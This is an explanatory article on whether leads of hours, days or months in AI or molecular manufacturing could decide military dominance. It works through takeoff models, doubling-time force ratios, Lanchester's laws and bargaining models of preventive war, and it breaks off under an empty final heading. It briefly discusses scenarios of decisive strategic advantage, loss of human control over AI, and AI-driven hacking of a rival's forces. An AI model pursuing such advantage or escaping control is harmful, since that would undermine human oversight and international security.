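# Short technological leads and the balance of power: can hours or days decide?

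## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In military affairs, a technological lead is the time between one state reaching a capability and its nearest rival reaching it. The capability can be a working laboratory invention or a weapon that troops already have, and a lead in the first does not guarantee a lead in the second. Since the 1980s, some writers on advanced manufacturing and artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a future technology could develop and be turned into weapons so quickly that a lead of hours or days would decide which state dominates.

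That argument combines three separate questions: whether a short lead can win a battle, whether it can settle the balance of power (the distribution of military and economic strength among the leading states), and whether fear of a rival's lead can cause a war. Answering yes to one does not answer the others. For example, an army can win a battle with a surprise weapon and still lose the war, and fear of a lead might cause a war even if the lead itself were worthless.

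### Where the claim comes from

The American engineer Eric Drexler gave an early version of the claim in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he described molecular manufacturing, the building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines he called assemblers. Because assemblers could build more assemblers, Drexler reasoned that they could become abundant in days and let a state build a decisive military force almost overnight. His estimate of days is for production within one state, not for its lead over the nearest rival. A state with a five-year lead could take months to build its force and still finish first.

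Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, applied the argument to arms races in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He imagined two rivals with roughly equal technology, both able to make self-copying factories, and asked what happens when one of them starts building weapons first. Because the factories multiply, he argued, neither side could risk any delay. This short lead, measured in hours, is a head start in mobilisation between states that have the same invention. Gubrud was sceptical about leads in invention itself. He thought that several industrial countries would probably develop assemblers at about the same time, partly because the cost of the work rises steeply the earlier a country wants to finish it. A country that did pull ahead would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order on the rest.

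With *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known AI form. He asked how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human intelligence to one radically beyond it, a transition he called the takeoff. As *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets out, he distinguished a slow takeoff (decades or centuries), a moderate one (months or years) and a fast one (minutes to days). Behind these stands a simple equation:

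rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, each improvement increases the effort available for the next, and growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises to match.

Bostrom's "minutes to days" is the length of a fast takeoff, not the length of a lead. The leads he describes are much longer. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) reports from his next chapter that the leading projects in some historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Suppose one project is three months ahead of another. If the takeoff lasts two days, the leader finishes it about 88 days before the rival begins. If the takeoff lasts two years, the two projects spend 21 months of it side by side.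 A fast takeoff therefore makes a lead of months matter more, and a takeoff of a few hours would let even a one-day lead separate a superhuman system from a human-level one. Whether that gap in AI capability is also a gap in military power depends on what the leader can do with the system straight away.

Early readers disputed the fast takeoff itself. *Superintelligence 6* rebuilds the case for it in ten steps but doubts that the argument holds. It identifies the weakest step as the assumption that rapid progress before the machine drives its own improvement would either already be explosive or bring the machine close to driving it. Even if every step holds, the conclusion is a transition "within minutes to years", which does not specifically support hours. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects more bluntly that scientific and engineering projects do not work on timescales of hours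 or days, though it allows that future AI might change this to some degree.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano added a different objection as a guest contributor to Grace's summary. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A state that already commands a large share of world output would need a far smaller jump, so his estimate fits a company better than a great power.

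Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the version of the claim that now circulates most in arguments about the United States and China. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he usually measures leads in years. He argues that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could bring a decisive military advantage. He writes that "mere months" could be decisive only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, and even then he calls this only plausible. He thinks it could happen because the first superhuman systems might cripple a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had deployed those systems widely. Elsewhere he contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month one, but there the extra time is for making the AI safe.

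"Intelligence explosion" is the mathematician I. J. Good's phrase for a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. It remains a hypothesis. Aschenbrenner's chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* describes automated researchers compressing a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues more cautiously that the feedback might produce an explosion under certain conditions, and that growth towards infinite speed is harder to get than recent economic models implied. The paper treats the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes, as pivotal. This matters for claims about hours because a loop that takes a month cannot compound within a day.

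Recent policy writing has tended not to specify how long a decisive lead would have to be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first automates AI research could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. The paper traces this doctrine to Aschenbrenner, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others. It also describes two rival doctrines, one holding that humans will lose control of such systems, so that no state wins, and the other that AI will replace much human work without letting any one actor prevail over the rest. The dominance doctrine does not specify how small the lead can be. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) put first on his list the possibility that artificial general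 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, might give a significant first-mover advantage through a sudden "wonder weapon". This claim is also about who gets there first, and it does not specify the length of the lead.

### Durations, power and stability

Four lengths of time need separate names.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | L | The time between one actor's reaching a capability and its nearest rival's reaching the same one. L stands for a lead in invention. |
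| Fielding time | F | The time from a working invention to weapons in use in numbers that matter, with trained users. |
| Countermeasure time | C | The time a rival needs, once it has seen a weapon, to blunt it without copying it. |
| Window of advantage | W | The period in which one side has the capability in use and the other has neither a match nor a countermeasure. |

Doubling time is how long a growing quantity, such as output or forces, takes to double. It measures growth rather than a lead, but a short doubling time may make a short lead matter more.

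The claim about hours is most disputed on fielding time. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects a lag between idea and use almost always, because engineering, production and training take time. An AI might design a superb drone swarm, but somebody would still have to build factories, and an army would still have to make thousands of decisions about how to operate the swarm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the related view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons, and that slow progress in robotics may keep AI from speeding up their manufacture enough, at least in the short term. Both points apply much less to an attack through software, so Aschenbrenner's hacking route is important to the case for short leads.

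A first-mover advantage is any gain from adopting a technology first that later adopters cannot have. A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. A state could easily have the first without coming close to the second. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, says that a decisive strategic advantage would require the leader to outpace its rivals. If capability grew gradually, rivals could keep up with projects of their own. The leader would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, for example with a disarming strike, an attack that destroys an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used in reply.

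Nuclear weapons also complicate the balance of power. Fearon argues that before 1945, relative strength largely determined whether a state could resist invasion. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. On his account, a new technology could greatly shift the distribution of strength without giving the leader control over nuclear-armed states.

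Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have no strong incentive to strike first or to race ahead. It has two parts, which Gubrud took from Cold War theory. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain much by striking first in a confrontation. Two drivers who reach the last free parking space together both have reason to rush for it, but they wouldn't if a dozen spaces were free. Arms race stability means that neither side would gain much by surging ahead in the quantity or quality of its arms. If a café puts up a bigger sign and the café opposite copies it within a week, neither has much reason to start. But if the first to expand could take all the customers permanently, both would have a strong reason to expand first.

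When stability fails, a state may start a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, or launch a pre-emptive strike because it believes the rival is about to attack. Preventive war often stems from a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so the other state may prefer to fight now.

The lead does not have to be real to have these effects. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. The volume's editors infer that fear of a disarming strike could motivate preventive action even if such a strike were technically infeasible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage,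 as a serious security risk in its own right. In 1997, Gubrud did not find a large unilateral lead plausible, but he called the fear of one "the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race".

### The timing test

The definitions allow a simple test of any claim that a short lead will decide the outcome. The test is bookkeeping and doesn't depend on any particular theory of war.

Start the clock when the leader's invention works. The leader fields its weapon after its own fielding time, F(leader), and at that moment the window opens. The rival makes the same invention at time L and fields it at L + F(rival). If the rival first sees the weapon when the leader fields it, a countermeasure arrives C later. The window closes when the rival has a match or a countermeasure, whichever comes first, so its length is:

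W = the smaller of L + F(rival) − F(leader) and C

If both sides field equally fast, the fielding times cancel and W is the smaller of L and C. The window then can't be longer than the lead, and a quick countermeasure makes it shorter.

The advantage of inventing a weapon first depends heavily on how long each side takes to field it. In a hypothetical case, the leader invents a weapon two days before its rival and needs 60 days to field it, and the countermeasure time is 30 days. If the rival also needs 60 days, the window lasts two days. If the rival needs 90 days, its own weapon would arrive 32 days after the leader's, but the countermeasure closes the window after 30. If the rival needs only 50 days, it fields the weapon eight days before the leader, despite inventing it later.

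The lead decides the outcome only if the leader can obtain the political result, such as a surrender, a treaty or a rival without nuclear forces, before the window closes, and only if that result outlasts the window. Wrecking the rival's programme for good would meet this test, but winning a battle and then facing the same weapon a week later would not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises arguments for an AI race for assuming that temporary speed advantages turn into permanent strategic positions.

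The window can be shorter or longer than the formula gives. A rival may learn of the weapon early, through spying or a visible trial, and begin work on a countermeasure before the window opens. This shortens the window and may prevent it from opening at all. When forces double quickly, the force that counts as "numbers that matter" keeps growing, so a rival may build a force that would have been enough yesterday but is far too small today. Its effective fielding time is then longer than the leader's, and the window can outlast the lead. The claim that hours can decide requires either an effect like this or a weapon that achieves its political result within hours.

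Growth models are relevant to that possibility and to how much new production methods could shorten fielding time. Case histories, comparative studies and current conflicts show how long fielding and countermeasures have actually taken, and measurements of AI progress show the size of the present lead. Technical assessments of nuclear forces are the evidence on whether a leader could get its political result from a nuclear-armed rival in time. Bargaining models, experiments and simulated crises mostly address the fear of a lead, which can cause a war even when the lead would fail the test.

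## Growth models: how a few hours could become a large gap in forces

The timing test has one exception that favours short leads. If forces double quickly enough, a rival that fields the same weapon slightly later may end up far behind in numbers. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* explains how that could happen. Nobody has built the machines his argument assumes, so his figures are guesses, but his reasoning applies to any factory that can make more factories.

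### Production that doubles

Gubrud starts with two states that both have assemblers and roughly equal resources. At first, a small stock of general-purpose machines only copies itself, and he supposes that a copy might take as little as 15 minutes. Once there are enough machines, they build a second set better suited to making finished goods, and the second set makes the weapons. Each stage might take minutes to hours, and the whole build-up might take as little as a day.

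Only the copying stage has to double for a delay to become expensive. One machine becomes two after 15 minutes, four after half an hour and 16 after an hour. A state that starts one generation late has half as many machines as its rival at every later moment, so when both turn to making weapons, it makes half as many. Gubrud put the cost of each lost generation at roughly two to one in force levels. Two lost generations cost four to one, and in general:

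force ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

The lead in this formula is a head start in production, so it is a lead in fielding. It equals the lead in invention only if both states take the same time to go from a working machine to the start of mass production.

If forces double every 15 minutes, a one-hour head start is four doublings, which gives the leader 16 times its rival's forces. If they double every day, a one-day head start gives the leader twice its rival's forces. If they double every four months, a day is less than a hundredth of a doubling, and the leader has about 0.6 per cent more than its rival.

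Gubrud thought even a few-to-one advantage might let a first strike succeed. If "a few" means three, a one-day lead produces that advantage only if forces double at least every 15 hours, and a one-hour lead only if they double at least every 38 minutes.

The formula covers only what the new process makes, and existing weapons dilute the gap at first. Suppose each state already has 1,000 comparable weapons, and the new process starts with the equivalent of one more and doubles that amount every 15 minutes. An hour after the leader starts, it has 1,016 weapons, and a rival that is just starting has 1,001. After two and a half hours, the totals are 2,024 and 1,064, or nearly 2 to 1. After five hours, the old weapons hardly matter and the ratio is close to 16 to 1.

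Gubrud also expected the first assemblers to be slower than later ones. The first ones might need special surroundings, such as vats of fluid, along with purer raw materials and more energy. The 15-minute figure therefore fits a mature technology better than a new one.

### The ceiling on growth

Doubling stops when matter or energy runs out, and Gubrud thought this might happen within hours. If two states have equal resources and equally fast machines, the laggard follows the same growth curve as the leader and reaches the same ceiling, delayed by the length of the lead.

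Suppose each side doubles every 15 minutes and reaches its ceiling after ten hours, and the rival starts one hour late. When the leader reaches its ceiling, the rival has a sixteenth as much. Fifteen minutes later it has an eighth. After half an hour it has a quarter, and after an hour the two are level. In the example with 1,000 existing weapons on each side, the leader has at least a 2 to 1 advantage from about the third hour until shortly before the eleventh. This advantage lasts much longer than the one-hour lead, but a fleet that needed two days to cross an ocean would still arrive after the rival had caught up.

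Small differences in replication speed can matter more than the head start. If the rival's machines copy themselves every 12 minutes and the leader's every 15, the rival makes up a one-hour deficit after five hours and then pulls ahead. A rival with twice as much usable matter and energy ends up twice as strong, whoever started first. Gubrud considered exactly matched technologies unrealistic, and he expected each side to try to seize extra material in disputed places such as the oceans and space. A brief lead could last if the leader took and held most of the unclaimed material, because the limit on its strength would then be permanently higher than its rival's.

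Even so, Gubrud was not convinced that one state would dominate the others. He expected politicians to lack the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal, and he thought democratic leaders would hesitate to start an unprovoked war even against a big country without nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the likely targets would hurry to catch up.

He worried more about a race between equals. A state that knew it had fewer resources might start building in secret and, once discovered, feel it had to use its advantage before losing it. A long-dominant power might attack a newcomer that was building quickly. In the sea and in orbit, the two sides' machines would be so close together that a co-ordinated surprise attack could destroy many of them before the rest reacted.

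### From a force ratio to a battle

A numerical advantage doesn't translate directly into victory. The usual way to estimate its value is a pair of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War. Call the two forces A and B, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one unit of each destroys enemy units:

rate of A's losses = *b* × number of B
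rate of B's losses = *a* × number of A

If both sides fight to the finish, the side with more "fighting strength" at the start wins, where:

fighting strength = unit quality × number²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force has more weapons firing and the enemy must destroy more targets to defeat it.

The square law makes a head start more valuable. A 2 to 1 advantage in numbers becomes 4 to 1 in fighting strength, and 16 to 1 becomes 256 to 1. The table applies the law to the cases above, assuming both sides have equally good weapons. The last column shows how much of its force the leader would lose while destroying all of the rival's.

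| Head start | Doubling time | Force ratio | Leader's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 2 to 1 | 13% |
| 1 day | 4 months | 1.006 to 1 | 89% |

In the last case, the leader wins on paper with about a tenth of its force left. In a real battle, luck or a slightly better plan would easily outweigh an advantage of 0.6 per cent. At the other extreme, a leader with 16 times the force could expect to lose almost nothing, which helps explain why Gubrud thought a short delay would be so frightening.

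The same law limits what better technology can do for a small force. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette, 2026), examines the contest between quality and quantity. One of its examples is Germany's Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. According to *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a ScienceBlog article on the report, the jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would cancel that advantage, because three squared is nine.

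Numbers can quickly outweigh quality. If 92 Me 262 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) faced 1,415 Mustang sorties, the Mustangs would outnumber the jets by about 15.4 to 1. The square of that ratio is about 237, so each jet would need to be about 237 times as effective as a Mustang to make the fight even, and an advantage of 9 to 1 would be far too small.

That calculation depends heavily on the law's assumptions:

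- Every unit can find and fire at any enemy unit.
- Fire is aimed, and it shifts to a new target as soon as the old one is destroyed.
- Each unit's effectiveness stays constant throughout the battle.
- Both sides commit everything at the start, and nobody retreats or receives reinforcements.

Aircraft that fly at different times of day violate the first and last of these assumptions. If a battle is a series of duels, a linear law fits better, and fighting strength is quality times numbers. The jets in the example would then need an advantage of 15.4 to 1 for an even fight. With an advantage of 9 to 1 they would still lose, but by a much smaller margin.

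In another of the report's examples, the choice of law changes the winner. ScienceBlog describes 300 advanced autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones, with each fighter able to kill nine enemies for every loss. Under the square law, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. This calculation treats "9 to 1" as the kill ratio in a fight between equal numbers. Because the fighters are outnumbered from the start, they kill only about two drones for each fighter lost. If they killed nine for every loss throughout, they would destroy all 950 drones and lose just over 100 of their own.

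Real air battles were more complicated than either law. In Zimmer's account of the American raid on Berlin on 18 March 1945, more than 1,220 bombers and scores of Mustangs faced heavy anti-aircraft fire as well as the jets, which were using air-to-air rockets in combat for the first time. A jet could do its job by shooting down a bomber without ever fighting a Mustang. Fuel shortages and unreliable engines also held the Me 262 back, so numbers alone don't explain why it had so little effect on the war.

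The Dupuy Institute's *TDI Friday Read* discusses a wider criticism of models of this kind, which is that researchers have little empirical knowledge of how combat works. Specialists call this the "base of sand" problem. Lanchester's law is therefore useful for showing which assumptions matter, but it can't predict who would win a future war.

The law still suggests how a rival might counter a better weapon without copying it. The RAND report estimates that a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. A state could therefore buy 4.7 robotic fighters for the price of one J-20, and under the square law that many could offset a quality advantage of about 22 to 1. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* makes a similar point about a calculation that gave American fighters a 27 to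 1 advantage over Chinese ones. China would not need equally good aircraft, because it could narrow the gap somewhat and make up the remainder with more fighters.

Deception can also weaken the better force. According to the RAND report, AI is likely to help armies hide by managing decoys, false radio traffic and the timing of movements. Even a very capable AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have. An attacker that has to search for targets loses part of the benefit that the square law gives to aimed fire.

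Missiles and attack drones make moving first important again. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) applies Lanchester's laws and the salvo equations of the American naval officer Wayne Hughes to cheap drones. The salvo equations treat combat as a few large exchanges of fire, in which a side's losses depend on how many incoming weapons get past its defences and how many hits each target can survive.

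In a simple model of a naval battle, two fleets have ten ships each. Each ship can launch four missiles and shoot down two, and one hit sinks a ship. If both fleets fire together, 20 missiles get through on each side and both fleets sink. If one fleet fires first, it sinks the other and loses no ships. Firing minutes earlier can therefore decide a battle between equal fleets, though the fleet that fires first may not have invented the missile first.

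### Why AI might make months decisive

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's main argument is about quality. He compares a future lead in superintelligence with the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

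He then supposes that billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, making progress more than ten times as fast. At exactly ten times, a lead of two or three years would be equal to 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches his claim that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was.

For a three-month lead to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run 80 times as fast as before. A one-day lead would require progress about 7,300 times as fast, and a one-hour lead about 175,000 times. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim speeds like these. His case for "mere months" depends on an intelligence explosion. Besides the hacking attack, he suggests that a state with the first superhuman systems could threaten enemy leaders with small drone swarms, or use new biological weapons, before it had rebuilt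 its whole military.

Gubrud had already objected to drawing lessons from the Gulf War. He described Iraq as heavily armed but outnumbered, a technological generation behind, short of domestic resources and without allies. He thought its defeat did not show what would happen between roughly equal powers. Aschenbrenner says the coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, so the two disagree about how much numbers contributed. Both writers allow that a large technological lead can produce a very quick victory. In this case the lead was decades long, although the fighting lasted only 100 hours.

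Aschenbrenner's second argument is that the leader could outproduce its rivals. He expects robots to automate physical work and thinks economic growth could plausibly reach tens of per cent a year. Robot factories would then multiply, and the leader might make billions of drones. But an economy that grows by 30 per cent a year takes about two years and eight months to double. At that rate, a three-year lead over an equally fast-growing rival gives an advantage of about 2.2 to 1, and a one-day lead gives an advantage of less than a tenth of one per cent. Against a rival that isn't growing quickly, the gap widens every year, which is why he expects the leader's economy to be far larger within a decade, but growth at these rates is still too slow for one day to matter.

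### Whether the lead survives the acceleration

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if the takeoff were fairly slow. He reasoned that during the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others might have been able to dominate them. If AI made innovation ten to a hundred times as fast, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months. He thought a project might keep such a lead by using everyone else's published ideas and hiding its own. AI companies already operated for years on investors' money, so a project might not need to sell its discoveries.

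Paul Christiano, who had earlier questioned Bostrom's account of a leading project, objected that a secretive project that refuses to sell its technology earns less than its competitors and so can buy less computing power. In an economy growing very quickly, an investor who started out rich would soon be poor relative to others. Kokotajlo accepted in their discussion that such a project's lead would shrink as its share of funding shrank, and later acknowledged that his original argument contained a mistake.

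Kokotajlo pointed out that a government might avoid the funding problem by taxing the growing economy and spending the money on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about companies.

If two projects speed up equally, the gap in capability between them stays the same. Suppose one is ten research steps ahead and each completes one step a month, so the lead is ten months. If both become ten times as fast, the same ten-step gap is a lead of only one month. The gap grows only if the leader speeds up while the rival is still working at the old pace. An intelligence explosion could cause this if only one side had the AI systems driving it.

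This makes theft especially important. *Situational Awareness* warns that China could steal a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and start its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thinks China might even overtake the United States if it were less cautious. *Against racing to AGI* gives the same weakness as a reason not to expect a large lead at all. It cites a five-level security scale on which a company at level five can resist the best-resourced state attackers. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and the paper says that a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to four or five. A thief would still need enough computers and skilled people to run and improve the model.

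A rival can also catch up without stealing the weights. It can train its own model on the leading model's answers, a method called distillation, and may be able to get those answers as an ordinary customer. *Against racing to AGI* also cites work suggesting that returns to extra computing power and data diminish, so that pushing the frontier is harder than catching up. But the paper allows that a large lead may still open up if each AI system finds much more efficient ways to train the next and those improvements don't quickly become harder to find.

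The paper's other main objection is that the rival may be only slightly behind, and a small lead may not be enough to dominate it. Suppose that AI passes through a long series of capability levels. Advocates of a race tend to assume that at some level, AI lets its owner dominate everyone below, including a rival just one level down. The paper suggests that dominance may instead require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. At one level a month, the leader would then need to be 15 months ahead. A one-day lead would be enough only if AI advanced 15 levels in a day.

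### What would have to be true for days to matter

The first requirement for a few hours' lead to become a large gap in physical weapons is production that can copy itself within a day or so. Gubrud noted that any fully automated production system could in principle reproduce itself, but he expected ordinary manufacturing to do so far more slowly than assemblers. If automated factories doubled once a year, a one-day lead would give an advantage of about 0.2 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* points to slow progress in robotics, which would help keep the doubling time long. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* also rejects a sprint to a single invention, and describes the AI competition as a marathon to spread the technology through society.

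Supplies would have to keep pace as well. A factory that can double in a day will stop doubling if it has to wait a month for chips, metal or electricity. Once existing stocks run out, the slowest essential input sets the growth rate of the whole system.

The timing test still applies, so the leader needs forces that can act almost as soon as they leave the factory, without months of training or weeks of travel.

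Software comes closest to meeting these conditions. A state can copy a program onto many computers in minutes, so doubling time hardly limits a cyber weapon. The weapon's effect depends on how many enemy systems share the weakness it exploits, how much damage it can do to those systems and how soon the defender repairs them. Extra copies add nothing once the attack stops working, so the growth formula and Lanchester's law are little help in estimating the result.

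In a July 2026 letter assessed by IFP, a policy institute in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies claimed that their firms were close to fully automating AI research and development. If they are right, the time needed to improve AI software could fall sharply. The time needed to double the number of drones or missiles wouldn't fall as fast, because they also have to be manufactured.

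For the same reason, a trend on an AI benchmark can't go directly into the force formula. Suppose the length of the programming tasks an AI system can complete doubles every four months. A one-day lead then means that the leader's system can complete tasks about 0.6 per cent longer. It doesn't mean that the leader has 0.6 per cent more missiles, or missiles that are 0.6 per cent better. The military effect could be zero if the tasks have no military use, or large if the extra ability is just enough to break into a vital network. Estimating the effect would require evidence about particular weapons and defences, which a benchmark score doesn't provide.

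## Bargaining and race models: when a temporary lead makes war more likely

Political scientists use bargaining models to study why fear of a rival's lead might cause a war, which growth models can't explain. In these models, each government compares what it expects from fighting with what it could get from a deal. A technological lead matters because it changes a side's chance of winning. The models show which combinations of speed, cost and mistrust would leave two sensible governments without a deal that both would keep, but they can't give the probability of a real war.

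### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, begins by asking why states fight when a peaceful settlement could leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and the war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side (half of 100, minus 10), so any split that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both than war.

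Part of Fearon's answer is private information. Each side knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it. A state with a secret technological lead has the same problem. It can't bargain with a weapon its rival doesn't know about, and once it reveals the weapon, the rival can start work on a countermeasure.

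Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information fails to explain many wars. In standard models based on private information, a state that knew exactly what its opponent wanted would always rather meet those demands than fight. But Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. Better intelligence about a rival's AI programme could likewise reassure a government or convince it that it has to act.

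Powell puts more weight on the commitment problem, the other part of Fearon's answer. Both states would prefer a binding promise of restraint to a war, but nobody could enforce the promise once the rising state became the stronger one.

### A two-period version

A model with two periods, one before the shift in power and one after it, is enough to show how this works. It needs four quantities:

- *e* is the share of the total stakes that the two sides enjoy before the shift.
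- *p* is the declining state's chance of winning a war now.
- *d* is the fall in that chance once the shift has happened.
- *c* is the two sides' combined war costs, as a share of the stakes. It adds the declining state's cost of a war now to the rising state's cost of a war later.

The total stakes are worth 1, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. If the declining state fights now, it can expect:

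value of war now = p − its own war costs

To prevent this war, the rising state can hand over everything it has before the shift, which is worth *e*. Its promises about the later period are worth much less. By then it could fight and win with a chance of 1 − (p − d), so it will never settle for less than it would expect from that war. The most it will leave to the declining state is a share that matches the state's reduced chance of winning, plus whatever the rising state saves by not fighting:

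best peaceful offer = e + (1 − e)(p − d) + the rising state's war costs

War now beats every peaceful offer if the first amount is larger than the second. Rearranging gives:

(1 − e)d − e(1 − p) > c

The declining state loses (1 − e)d when its chances fall. Before then, the rising state can add at most e(1 − p) in compensation. War follows if the uncompensated loss is greater than the combined cost of fighting.

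Suppose the declining state has an even chance of winning now (p = 0.5), that chance will fall by 30 percentage points (d = 0.3), and the two sides' combined losses from war would equal a fifth of the stakes (c = 0.2). If only 5 per cent of the stakes come before the shift, the left-hand side is 0.285 − 0.025 = 0.26, which is more than 0.2, so the declining state fights. If half the stakes come before the shift, the left-hand side is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, and the rising state can easily offer enough to prevent war.

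This agrees with Powell's more general model, in which the states bargain over infinitely many periods and fight when the shift in power from one period to the next is greater than what they would together save by not fighting. Setting *e* equal to the weight his states give to the present period gives the same left-hand side. Powell measures losses from war as the fraction *f* of the stakes that fighting destroys, which makes the right-hand side f / (1 − f). A war that destroyed a sixth of the stakes would therefore match the example's 0.2.

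### What counts as a fast shift

Speed matters because it limits how much the rising state can concede while its concessions are still believable. The size of that effect depends on how far ahead leaders look. The table uses the numbers above and assumes the stakes are spread evenly over 20 years.

| Time until the shift | Share of stakes before it (e) | Uncompensated loss | Result if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
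| 1 day | 0.01% | 0.30 | War |
| 1 month | 0.4% | 0.30 | War |
| 1 year | 5% | 0.26 | War |
| 2.5 years | 12.5% | 0.20 | Break-even |
| 5 years | 25% | 0.10 | Peace |
| 10 years | 50% | −0.10 | Peace |

In this model, a shift in power that arrives in a day is hardly more dangerous than one that arrives in a year, because both are too fast for compensation to work. Hours therefore have no special importance, and a rival's expected gain over the next year or two is a plausible cause of war. If leaders cared only about the next two years, however, a shift one year away would leave half the stakes for bargaining, and the same states would stay at peace.

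The shift also has to be large, because even an instant one causes no war unless *d* is greater than *c*. If a new technology would shift power against the declining state by only 15 percentage points and war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, that state is worse off fighting, however fast the shift happens.

Very destructive wars fail this test. If fighting would destroy half of everything at stake, f / (1 − f) equals 1, so a state's chance of winning would have to fall by more than 100 percentage points to justify attacking, which is impossible. On these assumptions, preventive war between states that can ruin each other is never rational. A government might still attack if it valued survival far above everything else at stake, or if it thought it had a less destructive way to stop its rival.

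Concessions can themselves shift power, as when states bargain over a strategic hill or, perhaps, a supply of advanced chips. Fearon showed in later work that this need not cause a war. If each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, the stronger side demands one after another and the weaker side grants them. War becomes a risk when a small concession shifts the balance sharply. Powell calculates that the shift must be at least f / (1 − f), where f is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys, or 20 percentage points if war destroys a sixth. He considers such jumps less plausible for rivers and mountain passes. Whether AI has a comparable threshold is much less certain.

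### When a rival may be arming in secret

Powell's model of preventive war takes the shift in power as given, like uneven economic growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that large, rapid shifts often come from a decision to arm (discussed in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*). If a rival could see that decision, it could threaten war, and a state that took the threat seriously wouldn't start arming. In their account, uncertainty makes war possible because a state may hope to arm unnoticed, and its rival may attack on a mistaken suspicion.

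The two-period model can include such a suspicion. If the shift is almost instant and *q* is the chance that the rival really is arming, the declining state's chance of winning falls by q × d on average, so it does better by attacking if *q* is greater than c / d. With a possible loss of 30 percentage points and war costs of 0.2, it attacks if it is more than two-thirds sure. If it attacks whenever it is 70 per cent sure, three in ten of those wars will be against a rival that wasn't arming.

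A nuclear weapons programme needs special materials and facilities that spies can look for. An AI programme may be much harder to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capability is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could reasonably disagree about who was ahead.

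### The leader's own deadline

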